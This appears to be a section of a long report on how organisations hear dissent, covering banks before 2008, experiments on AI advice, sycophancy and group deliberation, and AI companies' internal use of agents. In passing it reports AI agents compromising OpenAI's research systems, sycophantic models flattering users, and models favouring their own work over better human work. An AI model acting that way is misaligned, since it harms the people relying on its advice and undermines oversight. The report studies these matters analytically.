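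In this case, the engineers' separate authority made Griffin answer them and take responsibility in public, though it did not give them the final decision. At Lehman, by contrast, the chief financial officer had the risk limit removed from a chart before the directors saw it.

It is hard to say whether the reform made the shuttle safer. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began to inspect shuttles in orbit, so even a longer run of safe flights could not have been credited to the technical authority alone. POGO notes that NASA keeps no central file of dissents, so nobody can easily check how often they changed a decision.

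NASA's anonymous safety hotline is much busier than the NRC's DPO process. Employees and contractors mail their reports to an outside company, which removes identifying details. They sent at least 808 in the 33 years to 2020, or almost 25 a year. NASA's workforce is larger, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is consistent with fear of reprisal keeping people from signing their names. Anonymity can also make reports harder to investigate, because investigators may need to question the person who noticed the problem.

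### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

The easiest procedure is to assign someone to disagree. A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred plan whether or not they believe the argument. A red team attacks the plan or system as an opponent would, so it can find new evidence, such as a way into a supposedly secure building, while a devil's advocate mostly offers arguments.

Critics assigned to argue the other side are easy to ignore because everyone knows they are only doing a job. Sincere critics can be treated the same way. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War, he meant what he said, but President Johnson's advisers came to treat him as their official devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote in 1968 that this suited everyone, because Ball felt he had done his duty and the others felt they had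 listened to the other side, while the war went on.

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues published an experiment that compared assigned critics with real ones. Groups discussed a problem while one member argued for a minority view. In some groups this person appeared to believe it. In others the experimenters openly asked the person to play devil's advocate, and the group either knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or didn't know. The real dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did, including the one known to agree with the assigned position.

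In a related 2001 experiment, Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate could backfire by prompting people to think of more reasons for their original opinion. In these laboratory studies, researchers counted and rated people's ideas, so the results are better evidence of how dissent affects thinking than of whether it improves decisions.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got a similar result in 2002 with people who had more experience of real decisions. They gave a business decision to 201 employees and managers in groups of three and noted what further information the groups asked for. Groups whose members all favoured the same option mostly asked for information that supported it. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, but a member who really preferred another option reduced it more.

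Devil's advocates are still better than nothing. Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving only an expert's recommendation. This finding matters for groups in which everyone truly agrees, because they have no real dissenter to listen to, and it is also why researchers have begun to try AI models in the role.

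Schulz-Hardt and another set of colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2006 on a problem called a hidden profile, in which a group knows enough to find the right answer but no single member does. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Anna and Ben:

| | Anna's strengths | Ben's strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three people | 0 | 4 |
| Known only to the first person | 2 | 0 |
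| Known only to the second person | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the third person | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

Each person knows Ben's four strengths and two of Anna's, so all three arrive preferring Ben. If they pooled what they know, they would choose Anna. But they already agree, so they are likely to discuss Ben's strengths, which they all know, and finish early.

In the experiment, 135 three-person groups each chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's favourite was wrong, and better still when one member preferred the right candidate from the start. Disagreement helped mainly because it made people discuss the candidates more thoroughly.

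Other researchers have confirmed how hard hidden profiles are. A 2012 analysis by Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The evidence that real disagreement helps is less independent, because Schulz-Hardt worked on two of the main studies. Participants in these experiments also did not risk a bonus or a career by disagreeing.

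Banks also had a hidden profile before 2007, since the mortgage analysts knew how fragile the BBB tranches were and the CDO desks knew how many they had bought. Both groups thought AAA securities were safe, so they had no disagreement that would have led them to share what they knew.

### Which warnings the procedures could have saved

Each procedure would have suited some of the failures before the crisis and been useless in others:

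| Case | What happened to the doubt | What might have helped | Why it might still have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS's super seniors | Most risk controllers had none | Independent review of the models | The reviewers might have trusted the same ratings |
| Rating agency specialists who calculated a correlation of 0.8 | They never wrote it up | A channel for unfinished work | They did not think mortgage CDOs were their job |
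| Joseph St. Denis at AIG | His boss kept him out of the valuation | A DPO with an outside panel | The panel might have reported months too late |
| Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman | Senior managers overruled her | A veto over higher risk limits | They could have replaced her sooner |

The problem in the first row is the hardest to fix, because channels and vetoes only help people who already have doubts. Reviews, red teams and devil's advocates are more likely to help because they make someone look for problems, as Goldman's daily price checks did.

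In the last row, requiring Lehman's executives to sign for the risk might have been more realistic than giving Antoncic a veto. Under a rule like NASA's, they could have raised the limit only after answering her in writing and accepting responsibility for the risk. The directors supported the growth strategy, so the bank might have gone ahead anyway.

A full veto would have been stronger, but vetoes are expensive, which can discourage people from using them. Suppose a bank considers 200 large deals a year, two of which would be disasters, and has a very good risk officer who spots 80% of the disasters and wrongly objects to only 5% of the sound deals. On average, the officer will block 1.6 disasters and 9.9 sound deals a year, so 86% of the vetoes will be mistakes. If a sound deal earns $10 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, the vetoes lose the bank $99 million and save it $1.6 billion.

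The bank may not appreciate this officer, though it should. The traders can name the ten deals they lost and the bonuses that went with them, but nobody can prove that the disasters would have happened without the veto. An officer who wants to keep the job may start using the veto only when certain, and very few people were certain about mortgages in 2006.

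## Experiments on AI advice and minority opinion

An AI model can argue against a plan without risking a bonus or a career, so it might make a useful devil's advocate. But it could also make dissent rarer if everyone in a firm consults the same model before a meeting. They may receive similar advice and defer to it, and anyone who still disagrees may speak less or be given less attention. Researchers have measured how similar AI advice is and how readily people follow it, but they know much less about what happens to the people who still disagree.

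### How much ten similar opinions are worth

When several advisors estimate the same thing, averaging their answers cancels out some of their mistakes, but not a mistake they all share. The effective number of independent opinions shows how much this matters:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the correlation between any two advisors' errors. If each advisor's error has variance σ², the average of n such errors has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of m independent errors has variance σ² / m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number. Ten opinions with r = 0.5 therefore carry as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

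| Opinions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Adding more opinions cannot raise the effective number of independent opinions above 1/r. Moody's diversity score for a pool of bonds had the same ceiling. If ten analysts put the same question to the same model, r will probably be close to 1, and a manager who hears all ten answers gets little more than one independent opinion. Consulting models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes.

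### Whether different models make different mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The comparison with random choice probably overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too.

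That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used as r in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tests. On the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

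*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for five models used to classify software packages. Their correlation was about 0.52, and together they were worth 1.6 independent evaluations.

The highest figure for forecasting is less convincing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But two people who pick probabilities at random will also have correlated errors, because both will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. If half the events happen and the random forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this correlation is about 0.86, so 0.77 is weak evidence that the models share particular mistakes.

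Some pairs of models do make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. A firm that wants a second opinion should therefore test which models fail on different questions, because knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to this.

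A firm cannot infer how often every model will be wrong at once from their average correlation, even if it is measured well. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied this with the Gaussian copula, which the rating agencies had used for CDOs. Fitted to the errors of 67 AI models on mathematics problems, the copula predicted that all of them would miss the same problem 2.3% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Chen attributes the gap to something that occasionally makes all the models fail together, which correlations between pairs cannot capture. The result rests on only 17 problems out of 330, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it. If it holds up, a firm that polls many models and takes the majority answer is exposed in the same way as the owner of a super senior tranche, protected against scattered failures but not against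 everything failing together.

### Sameness in open-ended answers

Managers often ask questions with no single right answer, such as what could go wrong with a plan. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used software to score how close pairs of answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request were 71% to 82% similar on average, while randomly paired answers scored between 10% and 20%.

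Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether those answers would have varied more.

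The critics also found a lot of concentration in their own data. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Pickpockets, glaciers and candles also turned up, mostly from models that offered several metaphors. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A manager who asks an AI model for the biggest risk in a plan will probably get the same answer as everyone else. Asking for ten less obvious risks may bring up a risk that only a minority would have thought of.

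### Following advice that is wrong

Following good advice is sensible, so an experiment on excessive deference needs advice that is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

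| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Financial incentives led participants to consult the AI slightly less and improved their accuracy, but participants with AI still rarely said "I don't know". When the researchers reminded participants of the money before every question, 8% of answers with AI were "I don't know", compared with 41% without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared without participants asking for it.

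J.P. Morgan's bankers largely stayed out of mortgage CDOs because they admitted that they lacked data. An AI advisor would have given them an estimate. If people accept such estimates as readily as they accepted the film answers, they may never form doubts, and that is harder to detect than someone suppressing a doubt.

The film questions are an extreme case, though. Few participants are likely to have had a firm opinion to give up, and they had no particular reason to expect an AI model to be wrong so often. Newer models also got most of the questions right.

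People do resist some wrong advice when they can judge the evidence for themselves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. People rejected 44% of its wrong advice and 32% of its correct advice with one version of the display. They rejected 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice with a second version, which made them more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad.

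Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but only a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and members of the public to make the same decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. A bank's specialists might do better on their own portfolio, but this result is a reason not to assume they would.

Agreement among several AI advisors adds to the pressure to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Predictions were more accurate with three advisors than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisors largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused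 people.

This makes correlated errors more dangerous. A person who sees nine models agree will reasonably treat their agreement as strong evidence, but Kohli's nine models were unanimously wrong far more often than independent advisors would have been.

Outside the laboratory, the one test of whether AI errors have spread to human judgement found no clear effect. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the AI models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no significant influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions.

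### Flattering the leader and the dissenter

Many AI models tend to agree with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. This makes their advice less uniform, because people with different views get different answers, but they don't learn much from hearing their own opinions repeated.

Suppose a chief executive wants to raise a risk limit and the risk officer objects. Each consults the same model in private. The chief executive gets the answer that the bank can take more risk, and the risk officer gets the answer that the limit is already too high. The risk officer may go into the meeting with more confidence and a better memo, which could matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise have kept quiet. The chief executive could have acted anyway, but may now feel that an independent advisor has checked the decision. If both become equally stubborn, the chief executive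 will usually prevail because the position carries more power.

It is unclear how much flattery from an AI raises people's confidence. Earlier studies cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that it makes people more confident. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed a topic with an objective AI, an ordinary one, or one of two flattering versions. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. The conversations lasted only three or four exchanges, and months of agreement might have a larger effect. Participants also rated the objective AI as less respectful than the others, which gives companies a reason not to sell it.

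Flattery from AI may also change how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which 1,604 people considered conflicts with others, either imagined or from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to act for the other person's benefit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that dealing with people came to seem harder over time. Workers interviewed or surveyed for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) expected that, as AI becomes more agreeable, ordinary disagreement from a colleague might feel rude. That is only a prediction, but it is a plausible reason people might stop listening to a dissenter who speaks no differently than before. None of these studies put a leader and a dissenter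 in the same group.

### An AI that speaks for the junior member

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put people in a position close to that of a junior risk officer. The 96 participants, recruited in South Korea, worked in 24 groups of four. Three members of each group played seniors, whose instructions favored safe choices. The fourth played a junior, whose instructions favored bold choices. The junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. The groups used an online chat to choose a team leader or a contractor.

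Every group made one decision without AI. For the other decision, half the groups had an AI that raised counterarguments after every eight messages. The remaining groups had an AI that did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature. The juniors rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays private messages |
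|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made juniors feel more satisfied and less isolated, but not psychologically safer. An earlier study of an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that juniors felt less alone and that their gain in psychological safety was not significant.

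Relaying messages anonymously was supposed to protect the juniors, but it made things worse for them. They watched the seniors disregard their ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The relay made sincere dissent look like devil's advocacy, which groups find easier to ignore. An anonymous channel that made clear a human colleague was worried might have worked better, though in a group of four everyone would have guessed who it was.

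Neither kind of AI changed how many messages the juniors sent. Juniors with the relay typed more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors tried each kind of AI, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The tasks had no correct answer, so the result does not show whether the groups should have listened to the juniors.

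### An AI that helps the group talk

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a task with a correct answer. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. In some groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The AI was not told which candidate was best. With the AI, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. Whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to the success rate.

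This is the best evidence that an AI can improve a group's decision without recommending an answer. A bank in 2006 might have benefited from an AI that kept asking what the mortgage analysts knew and the CDO desk did not. But Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with an AI reached unanimity much more often. They also sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a last holdout giving in, which is dangerous when the majority is wrong. Groups whose AI wrote to everyone did mention more of the private facts in the best candidate's favor, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7, so they were not just agreeing faster.

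Other experiments also found that an AI can broaden a group's discussion rather than make it more uniform. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to ten-minute discussions of AI in healthcare. Across two studies with about 4,400 people, the bot widened the range of arguments, even when it was labeled as an AI. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), the average similarity between people's own posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30 when AI agents took part. People who talked with a generic AI also felt more heard than those in all-human groups.

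AI can also bring a group's opinions closer together. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants thought through an issue with an AI before discussing it with others. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in these groups shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in groups without this preparation. The AI may have helped people understand one another or steered them all in the same direction.

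AI agents had a clearer influence when they joined the group as members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described an abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. Even when agents made up only a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final descriptions. The agents started out with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so they behaved like a small faction that had agreed on its position in advance. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually gave in. Describing a shape has no right answer, however, and people may defend a judgement about risk more firmly than a choice of words.

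### The missing experiment

There is no direct evidence that shared AI advice makes the remaining dissenters speak less or receive less attention. The experiments on deference mostly studied people deciding alone. The group experiments mostly used AI to encourage discussion rather than to recommend the same answer to everyone.

A direct test would give groups a hidden-profile task in which one member holds the fact that proves the AI's recommendation wrong. Members of some groups would all see the same recommendation, members of others would see conflicting ones, and the rest would see none. The researchers would record whether the informed member speaks, how often the others ask about the fact, and whether anyone responds to it by citing the AI, as the traders in Richard Bookstaber's imagined meeting cited AAA ratings.

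Even a good laboratory test would leave out much of what keeps people quiet at work. The juniors in Lee and colleagues' groups talked to strangers under false names for 20 minutes at a time, and the worst the seniors could do was withhold a bonus, whereas Lehman Brothers could replace its chief risk officer. Laboratory groups therefore probably understate the fear of speaking up. They may overstate deference, because an analyst who has studied a portfolio for months has more reason to trust their own judgement than someone guessing the color of a uniform.

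*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes a small field trial at a consulting firm of an AI system meant to help colleagues give one another feedback on how inclusive their meetings were. The system could change how people behaved, but only if they took time over it, and most declined to give feedback because the prompts did not seem to fit their meetings. Junior staff, who found it hard to criticise their superiors, had more to gain from the system than senior staff, but in most firms the senior staff would decide whether to keep it.

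## AI advisors in AI companies and governments

AI companies are probably the best place outside the laboratory to see how AI advice affects disagreement. Their staff use AI models more than almost anyone else, and in 2026 the companies published figures on that use. The companies also have to decide whether new models are safe to train and release, so ignoring a warning could be very harmful.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

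OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program and testing it.

Most of the agents' work was on tasks that a person had already chosen. OpenAI sorted what the agents wrote by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, chose which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

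Advice can have a lot of influence even when it is a small share of the text an AI writes. An agent might write thousands of lines of code for a researcher and one sentence advising her to drop the project, and the sentence could matter more. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) reports that the largest increases since January were in code, followed by technical help and review, at 158,800 tokens (fragments of words) per researcher per day. Review is a kind of advice, because the researcher is asking whether something is right.

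OpenAI's researchers also ask one another for less help. Fewer people came to the office hours that some teams held for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, and it may well be right. But people who answer colleagues' questions also hear about odd results from many projects, and they may notice a pattern that nobody working on a single project can see. If fewer people ask them questions, they may miss some of these patterns and never warn anyone. There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI.

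OpenAI published a second report with the same title in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. The monitoring result matters most here because whoever watches a training run is likely to be the first to notice a problem.

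In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could threaten dissenters more directly. Suppose a model drafts a reassuring memo, an analyst writes one that raises concerns, and a manager asks the same model which is stronger. The analyst may lose even with the better argument. Epoch AI did not test this situation. A manager could reduce the risk by asking a person to compare the memos.

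### Claude reviews its maker's risk report

Anthropic asked one of its own Claude models to review the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), and published the review in the report that August. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

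The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the review. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents, code and some of the staff's chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or blacked out too much of what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It pointed out its own conflict of interest, called the section candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms:

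- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had blacked out a whole incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific version.

Claude, acting as an AI advisor, also disclosed publicly that the decision to raise the risk estimate "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides.

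Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway, with the incident still blacked out, so the criticisms changed little. Bank regulators require effective challenge to include the standing to force changes, and Claude had no such standing. Anthropic also trained Claude and chose what to ask it and when. Still, Anthropic published the criticisms alongside the report, which few of the banks did with their own reviewers' criticisms of their figures.

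Claude had a less visible part in another section of the report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who help train its models. About 50,000 people had produced some 133 million exchanges. To find out whether anyone had misused this access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors had written:

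| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 |
| Left over, all read by staff | 62 |

The staff read another 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Their conclusion depends on what Claude flagged, because a dangerous conversation that it missed would not have reached them. Nobody could have carefully read all 133 million exchanges, but reading a random sample of the conversations Claude passed would take little effort and give an estimate of how many dangerous ones it misses.

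### Search, sorting and second opinions in government

Governments disclose much less about their use of AI, and the best-known cases date from 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate current use.

Most reported government uses of AI involve search and summaries. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool developed at the CIA that summarises public and commercial information and answers follow-up questions. In May 2025 the British government announced that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results close to those of officials. Even a summary that recommends nothing can leave out a minority view, since a concern that only three people raise may not become a theme. Comparing Consult's results with those of officials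 would not reveal the omission if the officials would have left out the same concern.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used AI services for a second opinion, to find out what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics worried that he would trust the answers too much. But a leader surrounded by people who agree ought to ask for the opposite view, and asking an AI takes less effort than finding a colleague willing to give it.

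None of these accounts describes a government adopting an AI model's recommendation over its officials' objections. They also do not show how often officials consult a model before deciding what to recommend.

### A speed-up of just under two

The best-documented dispute over a number at an AI company is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. It is met when the company sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the change.

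In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with a private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out most of this uncertainty.

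METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR later estimated a speed-up of about two for October, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026) gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With that much uncertainty, central estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same, although only the second is above the threshold.

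Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's review. It had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document dated the day before, the company's newest model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the general direction of the research. METR's review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may just have had newer figures.

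The dispute looks a little like the one at Lehman Brothers, where a reading close to a limit led to arguments about the limit. Anthropic also changed its thresholds in 2026. The one for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may help some attackers significantly but do not meet the new threshold. Lehman raised its limits because its executives wanted more business. A company may also revise a threshold because experience has shown the old wording was poor, and outsiders can't tell from the change of wording alone which reason applied.

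People wrote the August statement, and others objected to it. There is no sign that an AI advisor made the statement cautious or that anyone used one to defend it.

### Who speaks openly

The warnings at AI companies are public, and some come from very senior people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. That month the head of alignment at Anthropic posted a line from an essay by the company's chief executive: "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." In the earlier cases, no senior specialist at a bank said anything comparable in public before the losses.

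More junior people voice their concerns less openly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

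Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are at companies with thousands of staff, and a reporter looking for worried employees will find some. But the outcome is still unknown, so hindsight has not shaped these sources' accounts as it may have shaped the bankers'. The sources may have stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, or only because of the confidentiality agreements that such companies use.

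OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic also said that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

OpenAI had already accepted some disruption to its training for security reasons. In July, after its agents compromised its research systems, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it tightened security for its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to this kind of training on Astra fell by 59.2%. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of training hardly changed.

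### What protects an employee who objects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law written for these employees. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain staff who report a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. They must pass the reports to directors and officers at least every quarter, a guaranteed route to the board that the chief risk officer's objections at Lehman did not have.

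However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem outside that role may have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections, which mostly concern breaches of the law. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A modest doubt, such as whether a speed-up exceeds a factor of two, might not qualify unless the company had broken the law by misleading the public about it.

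The federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Now that Anthropic is public, the act could cover an employee who reports a belief that its filings mislead investors about risk. It does not cover reports of a danger that the company has described honestly. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people across the industry who report security weaknesses and other dangers.

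AI companies have tried to keep people quiet through ordinary legal agreements, without using a model. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise. HBOS had similarly settled with Paul Moore on terms that stopped him from speaking.

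### The links that held the banks' model in place

Modellers at the banks could not drop the Gaussian copula because several arrangements supported one another. Each has a possible counterpart in the use of AI advisors:

| Link | At the banks | At AI companies | In governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common model | Gaussian copula | Present | Unknown |
| A number needed for approval | Correlation, hedge size | Present, but people set it | Unknown |
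| Rewards tied to that number | Bonuses on first-day profit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Auditors who accept it | Accountants and risk controllers | Absent at Anthropic, unknown elsewhere | Unknown |
| Outsiders who use it too | Other banks, through Totem | Present, but only as users | Present, but only as users |

The evidence that staff rely on a common model is strong within each company. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, its own agent, and that the median researcher got more than 50 times as much text from the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. If OpenAI's models have a blind spot, most of its staff are exposed to it. The link between companies is weaker because each mainly has its own models to consult, although models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes.

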